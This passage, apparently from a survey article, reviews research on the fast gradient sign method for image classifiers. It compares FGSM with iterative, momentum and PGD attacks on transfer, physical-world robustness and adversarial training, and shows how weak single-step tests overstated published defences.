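Na and colleagues changed the type of example instead. Their cascade adversarial training adds examples that the basic iterative method has made on a network that is already adversarially trained. They compared three versions of the 110-layer CIFAR-10 network, all with a clean accuracy of 92.3% or very close to it:

| Training | Accuracy under FGSM, ε = 16 | Accuracy under the basic iterative method, ε = 4 |
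|---|---|---|
| Single-step adversarial | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Ensemble | 72.9% | 21.1% |
| Cascade | 66.7% | 33.4% |

The three networks' ranking by FGSM accuracy is the reverse of their ranking by accuracy under the iterative attack. Ensemble and cascade training also removed the label leaking seen in the first network. Cascade training reached 42.5% accuracy under the iterative attack when combined with a penalty for differences between the network's internal responses to a clean image and to its adversarial version, but this lowered clean accuracy by about one point. That test used a budget of only 4/255, half the usual size.

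## Since 2016: single-step examples against models the attacker cannot see

An attacker who can't see a target model's gradients can compute an adversarial example on another model, the source, and hope that it also fools the target. In several experiments from 2016 onwards, FGSM fooled the source model less often than iterative attacks did, but fooled other models more often.

### Transfer rates by type of attack

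In "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale", Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer between four ordinarily trained ImageNet classifiers: two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting parameters, an Inception v3 with a different activation function, and Inception v4. They used one network to make adversarial versions of 1,000 test images, changing each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255, and classified the results with the others.

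They reported two measures. The transfer rate starts from the images that the source classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, and gives the share of those that the target also misclassified. The error rate covers all 1,000 images. Averaged over the four sources and the twelve pairs of source and target, the results were:

| Attack | Error rate on the source | Transfer rate | Error rate on the other networks |
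|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 66% | 54% | 51% |
| Basic iterative method | 76% | 39% | 46% |
| Iterative, least likely class | over 99% | 12% | 31% |

The least-likely-class attack almost always fooled its source model but was the least effective attack against other models. Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of clean images, so the attack's examples added only about nine points to the other networks' error.

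FGSM's lead over the basic iterative method is 15 points by the transfer rate but only five by the error rate. The transfer rate describes an attacker who can choose which images to use and test them on the source model first. It probably overstates FGSM's lead, because FGSM fools the source on fewer images, and those are likely to be the easier ones for any attack. The error rate describes an attacker who has to alter every image. Between the two copies of Inception v3, the error rates were almost equal, at 52% for FGSM and 50–51% for the basic iterative method. FGSM's lead was clearer when an error meant that the true class was not among the model's top five guesses, with average error rates of 26% for FGSM and 17% for the basic iterative method.

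Every attack transferred better with a larger budget. Raising the budget from 8 to 16 increased the number of images that fooled the source model by less than 1%, but increased the number that also fooled the target by more than 20%. An attacker therefore has a reason to use a larger perturbation than is needed to fool the source, and FGSM always uses the whole budget.

Kurakin's team concluded that their adversarially trained network had some indirect protection, because it resisted single-step attacks and iterative examples transfer poorly. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed that this protection was weaker than it seemed, because single-step examples from other networks still fooled the network. They tested each defended ImageNet network against 20 transferred attacks, made by applying five methods to each of three unseen source networks and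 to all three combined. The FGSM attacks transferred most often.

The random step in R+FGSM made the attack stronger against the source model but weaker against other networks. When the source was an ordinary Inception v3, the step reduced the error rate on Inception v4 from 39.2% to 37.2%, and on the adversarially trained Inception v3 from 35.6% to 30.7%. Tramèr and colleagues say the randomised examples transfer at a much lower rate. This is fair when the source is adversarially trained, since error rates then often fell by seven to ten points, but between ordinary networks they fell by only one to four.

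### Overfitting to the source, or smaller perturbations?

Kurakin's team suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the parameters of the source network, but didn't test the idea. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) developed this explanation. Networks trained for the same task draw similar boundaries between classes, but each also has small regions of error that the others lack. An iterative attack climbs to a nearby local maximum of the loss, which may lie in one of these regions. FGSM computes its gradient only once, so it can't follow the loss into such a region. In the paper's terms, it "underfits" the source network, and it keeps to a general direction that other networks are more likely to share.

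They tested this by increasing the number of attack steps on Inception v3 from one to ten. The plain iterative attack soon fooled that model every time, but gradually became less successful against other networks.

Perturbation size could account for part of FGSM's advantage without any overfitting, since larger perturbations transfer better. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full ε. Dong's version of the iterative attack takes T steps of size ε/T, so a pixel changes by the full ε only if every step moves it in the same direction. Its perturbations are therefore smaller overall, as are those of R+FGSM, which leaves about half the pixels unchanged.

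An experiment with several source networks supports the overfitting explanation. Dong and colleagues attacked three networks at once by averaging their logits, then tested the examples on a fourth. FGSM fooled the fourth network on an average of 40% of images, and the plain iterative attack on 58%. With a single source network, the averages were 29% for FGSM and 24% for the iterative attack. FGSM still moved pixels by the full budget, so perturbation size can't explain why it fell behind. Attacking three networks together keeps the iterative attack from relying on the quirks of one, so its extra steps become an advantage.

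### Printed photographs

The attacker's images also pass through a camera before they reach the model. In their print-and-photograph experiment, Kurakin and colleagues did not adapt the examples for the camera, and they took the photographs by hand under ordinary indoor light.

The lead that FGSM's photographed examples had at a budget of 16 shrinks at smaller budgets. The table shows how many percentage points lower the accuracy was on photographs of altered images than on photographs of the clean originals:

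| Budget | FGSM | Basic iterative method | Iterative, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 43.4 | 23.9 | 11.1 |
| 8 | 21.6 | 21.5 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 19.6 | 15.7 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 11.2 | 8.1 | 3.0 |

Each entry comes from about 100 images, so differences of a few points mean little. FGSM clearly beat the basic iterative method only at the largest budget. The least-likely-class attack did worst at every budget, as it had when transferred between networks.

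Kurakin's team also tested images chosen by the attacker, keeping only those that the model classified correctly when clean and misclassified with at least 80% confidence when altered. At a budget of 16, printing and photography restored the correct label for 5.1% of the FGSM examples, 60.0% of the basic iterative ones and 87.5% of the least-likely-class ones. The basic iterative figure was only 40.4% for randomly chosen images, so the method's most confident successes were more fragile. Kurakin's team attributed this to the fine pixel adjustments that produce such high confidence, which is much the same explanation as overfitting to a source network. Changes of brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of FGSM and basic iterative examples.

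They also held a few printed images up to a phone app that ran a different classifier, and some changed its answer from right to wrong. This test combined both obstacles, the camera and the unseen model, but it showed only that the attack could work, not how often.

The conditions were favourable because the camera pointed almost straight at the page. Wiyatno and colleagues note that nobody had evaluated these examples under more varied angles and distances. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) followed the same procedure with an iPhone 13 Pro and budgets from 2 to 16, but distortion from printing destroyed the perturbations of both FGSM and PGD, and the model classified the photographs correctly. Different equipment may explain the conflict with the 2016 result. Accounting for the camera mattered more than whether the attack took one step or many, since both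 attacks worked again when they computed the loss from the model's output on the photographed image instead of the digital one. In many cases accuracy fell to zero.

### The momentum iterative method

Dong's team wanted an attack that was as strong as an iterative one against its source and transferred at least as well as FGSM. They kept the small steps but chose each direction from a running total of past gradients:

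mₙ₊₁ = μmₙ + gₙ / ‖gₙ‖₁

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + (ε/T) · sign(mₙ₊₁)

Here gₙ is the gradient at the current image, m is the running total, which starts at zero, and T is the number of steps. Dividing by ‖gₙ‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, stops a step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. The decay factor μ sets how much weight past gradients keep. Setting μ = 0 gives the plain iterative attack, while μ = 1 weights every past gradient equally. Each step still takes one gradient, so ten steps take as much computation as ten steps of the plain attack.

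Suppose one pixel's scaled gradient entries over four steps are 3, 2, −1 and 2. The plain attack moves the pixel up, up, down and up, so it finishes halfway to the limit. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 5, 4 and 6. All are positive, so the pixel moves up every time and finishes at the limit. A brief reversal in the gradient, which may reflect a quirk of the source model, no longer changes the pixel's direction.

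Dong's team tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet images that all their networks classified correctly. They used a budget of 16, ten steps and μ = 1. Four ordinary networks took turns as the source, and three further targets had undergone ensemble adversarial training. Average success rates were:

| Attack | On the source | On other ordinary networks | On ensemble-trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
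| FGSM | 65% | 29% | 11% |
| Plain iterative | 99.5% | 24% | 7% |
| Momentum iterative | 99.5% | 52% | 17% |

Adding momentum to the plain iterative attack more than doubled its transfer between ordinary networks without reducing its success on the source model. FGSM had a smaller advantage over the plain attack, and not in every case. When examples made on Inception v4 were tested on Inception v3, the plain attack succeeded on 35.8% of images and FGSM on 32.7%.

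Momentum therefore makes the conflict between strength and transfer much weaker, but doesn't eliminate it. The attack fooled its source model on nearly every image, but it fooled another ordinary network on only about half. Its transfer success stayed high as the number of steps grew to ten, while that of the attack without momentum fell. Transfer success was highest when μ was about 1 and declined at lower and higher values.

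The reason for the improvement is less certain. With momentum, successive steps pointed in more similar directions than in the plain attack, which Dong's team took as a sign that momentum helps the attack escape poor local maxima. They also acknowledged that steadier steps make the perturbation larger in L2 distance, which may itself help. In the one-pixel example, momentum doubled the final change. Their additional tests under an L2 limit don't show which explanation is right, because an attack with steps of length ε/T still reaches the limit only if it moves in a straight line.

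The attack succeeded much more often when it combined momentum with several source networks. With three ordinary networks as sources, it fooled the fourth on 79% of images on average. With 20 steps and the other six networks as sources, it fooled the ensemble-trained networks on 23–40% of images, compared with 6–15% for FGSM. Tramèr's team had found that combining sources didn't make attacks on such networks stronger, but their attacks didn't use momentum and their sources didn't include other defended networks. Dong's team won both the targeted and untargeted attack contests in a 2017 competition. Tramèr's network had led the first defence round of the same competition.

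### Where FGSM stands in 2026

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared more than a hundred published transfer attacks under common settings. Most of the attacks, including all those below, used ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, as the source model. The targets were three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers (a newer type of image model) and five defences. The test used 1,000 images and a budget of 16/255, and multi-step attacks ran for ten iterations.

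Their published averages include success on the source itself, which favours iterative attacks. The last column leaves it out:

| Attack | On ResNet-50 | Published average | Average on the 12 other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 30.3% | 28.7% |
| Plain iterative | 99.6% | 27.7% | 21.7% |
| Momentum iterative | 99.9% | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 77.5% | 75.7% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 91.2% | 90.4% |

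MEF looks for regions where the loss stays high all around the example, rather than at a sharp peak. OPS combines gradients computed on many transformed and randomly perturbed versions of the image. Both aim to avoid fitting details of the source model, and their examples transfer far better than those made with FGSM or momentum alone. They also need more computation, since the benchmark fixes the number of iterations but not the number of gradients computed in each.

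FGSM ranks second from last by published average among the 27 attacks that, like the momentum method, change how the gradient is calculated or used. Only the plain iterative attack ranks lower, so the 2016 finding still holds in its narrow form. FGSM fooled VGG-16, an older convolutional network, more often than it fooled the model used to generate the examples (54.6% versus 49.2%). But it succeeded on only 12–19% of images against the vision transformers, compared with 91–97% for OPS.

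Momentum's advantage over FGSM is also smaller here than in Dong's tests, at about four points across the other models. Against DiffPure, a defence meant to clean the image before classifying it, FGSM did slightly better than momentum, at 15.8% versus 13.3%.

The older attacks (FGSM, the plain iterative attack and the momentum attack) all scored between 39.7% and 40.6% against an adversarially trained target. Wang and colleagues count every wrong label as a success, including errors the target would have made on the clean image. Much of that 40% may therefore be errors that the attacks did not cause. Even OPS reached only 60.9% against this model.

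## 2017–2018: how much of the space one gradient step reaches

FGSM returns one corner of the perturbation ball if no gradient entry is zero and no pixel reaches either end of the brightness scale. It returns the same corner every time for a given image, label and model. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so its ball is a cube with 2³⁰⁷² corners, a 925-digit number. In 2017 researchers began to search the rest of the cube.

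### One corner among many

Clipping doesn't change this picture much. A black pixel can't become darker, so it stays black if the FGSM step would darken it. The result is still a corner, but of the smaller box formed by the valid images in the cube. Without clipping, a different budget gives another point on the same line from the original image. Targeted FGSM adds one corner for each wrong label, or nine more in a ten-class problem.

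Looking only at corners is a mild restriction, because stronger attacks usually end up at corners too. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) ran PGD to convergence on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found most of the resulting perturbations at corners of the ball. *Square Attack* (2019) reports the same pattern in successful perturbations. Its own attack changes square patches at random and searches only the corners.

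The larger restriction is that FGSM tries only one corner of the cube. In the earlier logistic regression example, an attacker could reverse up to 231 of FGSM's 784 pixel changes and still fool the model, so about 10²⁰⁵ corners would succeed. The cube has about 10²³⁶ corners, so a random guess would succeed about once in 10³¹ attempts.

*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) attributes FGSM's poor exploration of the ball to its fixed step of ε. Strong attacks also tend to move most pixels by the full ε, so the choice of signs probably matters more than the step size.

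### Random starts and restarts

Mądry and colleagues searched the ball with PGD, which works like the basic iterative method but first adds a random amount between −ε and ε to each pixel value. A restart is another run from a new random point. The tester keeps the run with the highest loss, or counts the image as a failure if any run fools the model.

The step size and the number of steps determine how much of the cube of allowed perturbations a run can cross. On MNIST, Mądry's team used a budget of 0.3, which makes the cube 0.6 wide, and steps of 0.01. A pixel that starts at one side can reach the other in 100 steps but not in 40. For training on CIFAR-10, they used seven steps of 2/255 in a cube 16/255 wide, one step too few to cross it.

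In the earlier two-pixel example, the starting point determined which peak small steps reached. From the original image, they reached the highest loss, 2.8, at (1, −1), but from (−0.5, 0.8) they stopped at a lower peak of 1.2, at (−1, 1).

With very small steps, a run ends at the lower peak whenever δ₂ starts more than 0.4 above δ₁. These starting points cover 32% of the square, so a run from a random start has a 68% chance of reaching the higher peak. With three random starts, the chance that at least one run reaches it is 97%.

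The gradient at the original image is (1, 0.2), which does not reveal the lower peak. Its dot product with (−1, 1) is −0.8, so by the linear estimate, moving there should lower the loss by 0.8, but the loss rises by 1.2.

### Where the peaks lie

Mądry and colleagues took five images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball, and ran it until the loss stopped rising. They did this for ordinary networks and for networks trained on PGD examples. For each image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers, and these losses were much lower for the PGD-trained networks.

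The peaks were about as far apart as one would expect random points in the ball to be, and the angles between perturbations were close to 90°. Two random corners of a 784-dimensional cube typically form an angle within about two degrees of 90°, which means they agree on about half the pixels. The peaks therefore had no more in common than unrelated perturbations do.

The loss dipped midway along the straight line between two peaks but stayed well above its value at a random point in the ball. So damaging inputs also lay between the peaks, at least along the lines tested.

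Some of the perturbations had a negative dot product with the gradient at the original image, as the lower peak does in the two-pixel example. FGSM can't find these perturbations, since it returns the one with the largest dot product the budget allows. Larger perturbations also aligned less closely with the gradient.

The narrow range of losses led Mądry and his co-authors to call PGD a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning that no other attack using only gradients should find much higher peaks in the loss. They compare this restriction to gradients with cryptography's usual assumption that an attacker has limited computing power. The claim remains a conjecture based on a small number of images, and they acknowledge that isolated, much higher peaks might exist. Exact tests by Tjeng's group show that PGD sometimes fails to find an adversarial example when there is one.

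Random starts don't always lead to different peaks, either. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) used 64-step PGD to sample 50 points around each image, but often got the same perturbation several times, particularly on adversarially trained networks, so it switched to FGSM with random starts for more variety. The loss may have been close to linear within the budget, which would explain the repeats. If the loss is exactly linear, every PGD run with enough steps ends at FGSM's corner, wherever it starts. Stopping after one step keeps more of the random variation but doesn't make the examples more damaging.

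Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues point out in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) that FGSM's single step doesn't generally reach even a local maximum of the loss. Taking more steps made a large difference in an experiment by Mądry and colleagues. With a budget of 8/255, FGSM reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 27.5%, while seven-step PGD reduced it to 1.2%. PGD did more damage than FGSM even when its examples were made on a separately trained copy of the network, reducing accuracy to 6.6%.

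FGSM examples from the copy left 32.9% accuracy, so PGD also transferred much better here. Kurakin's team had found the opposite on ImageNet. The two CIFAR-10 networks shared an architecture and training method, which probably helped PGD's examples transfer.

### Counting perpendicular directions

Another way to estimate the size of the damaging region is to count how many mutually perpendicular perturbations fool the model. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues searched for them using the gradient at the original image. They treated the loss as linear and limited the L2 length of the perturbation.

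Suppose a full-length step along the gradient would raise the loss by m times the amount needed for an error. A step of the same length in another direction raises the loss by less, in proportion to the cosine of its angle to the gradient, so it needs a cosine of at least 1/m to cause an error. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared cosines of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most m² of them can each cause an error. If m is 5, there are up to 25 such directions. The researchers didn't know how much the loss had to rise to cause an error, so they tried several values and kept the one that produced the most successful directions.

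For a fully connected MNIST network, they found an average of 44 successful directions per image, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. About 25 of the 44 also fooled a second network. Random perturbations drawn from the space these directions span fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. For two convolutional networks, they found only 15 directions on average, and about two of those transferred.

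These perturbations were large, with an L2 length of up to 5, the same as changing every MNIST pixel by 0.18. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average length of 1.36 on their own MNIST network. Shorter perturbations would overshoot less, and fewer directions would succeed.

#### The same search with a per-pixel limit

Tramèr and colleagues adapted the search to the L∞ limit in their work on ensemble adversarial training. Their method reverses the sign of FGSM's perturbation on chosen groups of pixels.

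An attacker can get four perpendicular perturbations by dividing the pixels at random into four equal groups. The first perturbation reverses FGSM's changes in the first group and keeps the rest, the second reverses the second group, and so on. Any two of them have opposite signs on exactly half the pixels, so they are perpendicular. Each matches FGSM on three quarters of the pixels and reverses it on one quarter, so on average it keeps half of FGSM's predicted gain.

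In general, k perpendicular perturbations can each keep 1/√k of the predicted gain, and the researchers prove that no set of k can agree better with FGSM's signs. With 100 perturbations, each agrees with FGSM on 55% of the pixels and keeps a tenth of the gain. In the logistic regression example, an attack can succeed with up to 231 pixel changes reversed. Four perpendicular perturbations would all succeed, because each reverses 196, but a set of 16 would fail, because each would reverse 294.

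They applied this method to 500 correctly classified ImageNet images, with perturbation budgets of 4, 10 and 16 out of 255, and tested at most 100 directions per image. On the standard Inception v3, they found more than 50 successful directions for 30% of images. FGSM would have returned one perturbation for each of those images.

For the network trained on single-step examples, at budgets of 10 and above, the search found no successful direction for about 80% of images, but it found at least 90 successful directions for most of the others. After ensemble adversarial training, only a small fraction of images had many successful directions.

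Images in the 80% could still have had adversarial examples. A single-step attack with an added random step had raised the same network's error rate from 22% on clean images to 64.8% at a budget of 16, so more than half of the images the network classified correctly had an adversarial example within that budget. If the 500 images were typical, the gradient-aligned search missed an adversarial example on at least a third of them. The search only covers directions that align with the gradient at the original image, and single-step training had made that gradient misleading.

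Mądry and colleagues objected more broadly that a gradient-aligned search would miss part of the damaging region even on a network whose gradients aren't masked, because some of their perturbations had a negative dot product with the gradient. The number of perpendicular directions is also a poor guide to the volume of the damaging region, since there can be a vast number of damaging corners between any two of them.

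#### Searching random slices

*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) confined PGD to randomly chosen subspaces of the input. When the change to each pixel was limited, the success rate depended almost entirely on the budget multiplied by the subspace's share of the dimensions. An attack with a budget of 8/255 in a random quarter of the dimensions should therefore succeed about as often as one with a budget of 2/255 in all of them.

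A linear classifier follows the same rule. If the attacker can change only a random quarter of the pixels, the sum of the absolute gradient entries falls to about a quarter of its full value, and a budget four times as large compensates. The paper treats the close match in its experiments as evidence that networks behave almost linearly near an image. The PGD peaks that point away from the gradient seem to conflict with this view, but an average success rate can follow a linear rule even when the most damaging perturbation for a particular image doesn't.

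### Training on FGSM examples or PGD examples

Mądry and colleagues also compared the two attacks as sources of training examples. They trained two CIFAR-10 networks, a ResNet and a version with layers ten times as wide, on ordinary images, FGSM examples or PGD examples. The table gives accuracy on all 10,000 test images, with a budget of 8/255 for every attack:

| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | Random step, then FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
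|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Simple, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Simple, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 55.9% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

A tester who used only FGSM would rank the FGSM-trained networks far above the PGD-trained ones. But PGD fooled the FGSM-trained networks on every test image, slightly more often than it fooled networks with no adversarial training. The FGSM-trained networks were also more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images, a sign of the label leaking that Kurakin's team had seen on ImageNet.

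Adding a random step before computing the gradient didn't expose the problem. It had caused many more errors on the adversarially trained Inception v3, but here the FGSM-trained networks kept at least 90% accuracy. Against the PGD-trained networks, it was weaker than plain FGSM, perhaps because the random step and the gradient step partly cancel out on some pixels and leave some of the perturbation budget unused. A single-step attack with a random start is therefore not a reliable check for masked gradients.

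#### The effect of network size

PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 points in the simple network and 7.9 points in the wide one. The wide PGD-trained network was slightly more accurate under 20-step PGD than the simple one. With FGSM training, accuracy under PGD was zero in both networks.

On MNIST, they started with a tiny convolutional network, with two and four filters in its layers and 64 hidden units, and repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest networks could learn to classify digits from ordinary images, but when trained on PGD examples with a budget of 0.3, they gave every image the same label. A robust network has to give the right label throughout the ball around each image, which takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images themselves.

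Training on iterative examples had given Kurakin's team no robustness on ImageNet, and they suspected that their network was too small. The results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 support the idea that network size matters, but they also show that this kind of training can work.

#### Why FGSM examples weren't enough

Mądry and his co-authors blamed the "very restricted set of adversarial examples" that FGSM produces. At any point in training, FGSM produces one altered version of each image, and the network can learn to classify that version correctly without becoming robust elsewhere in the ball. PGD starts from a new random point each time training returns to an image, so they saw no benefit in running it several times on the same image within a batch.

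PGD's training examples are also much closer to the worst case, which makes it harder for a network to reach the degenerate minimum by distorting its gradients. Their variety alone doesn't explain the difference, since the MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues trained on single-step examples with random starts still did poorly against PGD attacks.

Mądry and colleagues make an exception for small perturbation budgets, where the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar examples. In those cases, FGSM is a reasonable attack to train with.

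Mucsányi and colleagues count T + 1 forward and backward passes per batch for PGD training with a T-step attack, T for the attack and one to update the parameters. Seven-step training on CIFAR-10 therefore takes eight times as much computation as ordinary training and four times as much as FGSM training. The factor could be higher if the harder task needs more passes through the data or a larger network.

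### What FGSM misses on a robust model

Once a network is genuinely robust on most images, FGSM finds only some of its remaining errors. For a PGD-trained MNIST network at a budget of 0.3, Mądry and colleagues report:

| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4% |
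| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

FGSM reduced accuracy by 3.2 points, about a third of the 9.5-point drop under the strongest attack tested. On the wide PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, the strongest attack tested on it. FGSM's drop in accuracy there was about three quarters of PGD's.

FGSM does much better against an ordinary MNIST network. It reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%, so a stronger attack could not lower it much further. An ordinary network probably misclassifies so many of the corners around each image that the one FGSM tries is usually among them. Such corners are rarer in a robust network, so a single attempt is more likely to miss.

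Extra computation has diminishing returns. Increasing the number of gradients from one to 40 lowered the MNIST network's accuracy by 2.4 points, and increasing it from 40 to 2,000 lowered accuracy by another 3.9. Adding 60 steps to a single run lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and took 60 more gradients, while adding 19 restarts lowered it by 2.8 points and took 760 more. Even the lowest figures are only upper bounds on robust accuracy, and later researchers tested such networks with stronger attacks.

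### What a million gradients can buy

A tester with a fixed amount of computation has to choose between attacking many inputs weakly and attacking a few thoroughly. With one million gradient computations, the options include:

| Attack | Gradients per input | Inputs attacked |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 50,000 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 500 |

FGSM produces by far the most adversarial examples. At the rates for the wide PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, it would turn about 312,000 correct answers into errors, compared with about 21,000 for 20-step PGD. That is a good reason to use it when the goal is to produce many errors of any kind.

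When measuring robust accuracy, testing more inputs doesn't make up for FGSM's weaker attack. On the PGD-trained MNIST network, a million FGSM examples would give a very precise estimate of 95.6%, which is at least 6.3 points too high. The strongest PGD attack on 500 random images would give a less precise but more accurate estimate, near 89.3% with a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 points.

MNIST and CIFAR-10 have 10,000 test images each, so FGSM needs only 10,000 gradients to attack every image in either test set. Running it again would produce the same examples, so it would have no use for the other 990,000 of a million gradients. The same million would be enough for five runs of 20-step PGD on every test image. Stopping as soon as an image fools the model would save some of that computation, but not much on a robust model, because all five runs would fail on most images.

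In training, the parameter update takes one more unit of computation per image. A million units would cover ten passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with FGSM, or two and a half passes with seven-step PGD.

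## 2018–2026: testing defences, from one cheap attack to sets of strong ones

By 2017, Mądry's group had trained a network that kept 95% accuracy under FGSM and none under PGD, but researchers still published defences on the strength of single-step tests. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes one such defence, stochastic activation pruning, which its designers had tested only with a single step along the gradient. PixelDefend's high score on CIFAR-10 also came from a weak test and later collapsed. According to Uesato and colleagues, the strongest attack in its original evaluation was FGSM, computed on a separate, undefended network.

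### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a mathematical proof. Seven appeared robust because of obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

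Some of these defences contain an operation with no usable gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 on a ten-level scale. It was meant to break the linearity that Goodfellow's group had blamed for adversarial examples. A small change to the pixel changes the code only if the value crosses a level, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the model's output but replaced it with a ramp to compute the gradient. Accuracy at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255, fell from 50% to 0%. With adversarial training added, it fell from 80% to 30%, below the 47% that Mądry's adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

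Stochastic activation pruning sets randomly chosen units in each layer to zero, so the gradient from one run comes from a slightly different network from the one that classifies the altered image. Averaging ten gradients at every step gave a useful direction, and accuracy fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031. Averaging also defeated a defence that randomly resizes and pads the image, although its designers had called an attack over so many random choices "computationally impossible".

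PixelDefend and Defense-GAN run a long optimisation to clean each image before classifying it. Backpropagating through that optimisation can make the gradient vanish or explode, so the attackers again used an approximate gradient.

| Defence | Data | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Image transformations, such as JPEG compression | ImageNet | 0% |
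| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, a detector | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 55% |
| Mądry's adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The last two defences didn't obfuscate their gradients, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't reduce their accuracy below what their designers had claimed. Cascade training's 15% accuracy is for a perturbation budget of 0.015, at which Mądry's method keeps more than 70%. Cascade-trained networks had done much better under the basic iterative method at nearly the same budget, so even some iterative attacks gave only a loose upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

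### When one step beats many

Athalye and colleagues list several signs that misleading gradients have made an attack fail, including a single-step attack that causes more errors than an iterative one. With the same budget, an iterative attack can reach every point that FGSM can, and many others, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck at a local peak in the loss. Suppose the loss along the FGSM direction rises until 1/255, dips, then climbs much higher by 8/255. An attack with small steps may stop at the first peak, while FGSM jumps over the dip.

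The comparison has to cover a whole test set, because FGSM can beat a sound iterative attack on a few images by luck. Even then, it can expose a problem but can't rule one out. On Mądry's FGSM-trained networks, PGD caused far more errors than FGSM, as expected, yet the gradients at the original images were badly misleading. A distilled network would also pass the test, since a gradient of zero stops both attacks equally.

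The other signs are:

- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- Random sampling of 100,000 or more points in the ball finds errors that the gradient-based attack missed.
- A much larger budget doesn't produce more errors.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.

Thermometer encoding's own published tests had shown the first of these. The adversarially trained version kept 80% accuracy under a white-box iterative attack, but examples transferred from another network reduced it to 67%.

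### Attacking without the model's gradients

Uesato and colleagues avoided misleading gradients by estimating slopes from the model's outputs. Let f be the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, so that a negative f means an error. Their attack, SPSA, draws a random vector v whose entries are all +1 or −1, and computes

estimated gradient = v · (f(x + δv) − f(x − δv)) / 2δ

where δ here is a small fixed distance. It averages this over many random vectors, takes a step that lowers f, and repeats. The method compares points a finite distance apart, so it can pass over small ripples in the loss, and it works even when the model has no gradient at all. Uesato and colleagues say it is orders of magnitude less efficient than an attack that can use real gradients.

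The SPSA attack reduced the accuracy of a JPEG-compression defence on ImageNet from 15% to zero. Uesato and colleagues used it to break PixelDefend.

The denoising network that won the 2017 competition for defences has ordinary gradients throughout, so PGD could be run on it directly. Its designers had tested it only with examples computed on the undefended classifier, which left 75% accuracy. PGD on the denoiser and classifier together left 0%. The original test measured how well the examples transferred to a model with a denoiser added, and there was no reason to expect them to transfer.

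An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under PGD. SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. This is good evidence that problems with gradients didn't cause PGD to miss many errors, although both attacks could have missed the same ones.

Uesato and colleagues suggest asking, before any experiment, whether a test would detect adversarial inputs if any existed. FGSM computed on another network fails that standard.

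### The 2019 guidelines

In "On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness", Carlini and colleagues based a checklist on such failures. They write that FGSM was "never intended to be a strong attack", and that many defences resist it almost perfectly. They say testers may include it among other attacks but should never use it alone. They also warn against testing only with the attack used in training, however strong it is, and against counting near-duplicates, such as the basic iterative method and PGD, as separate tests.

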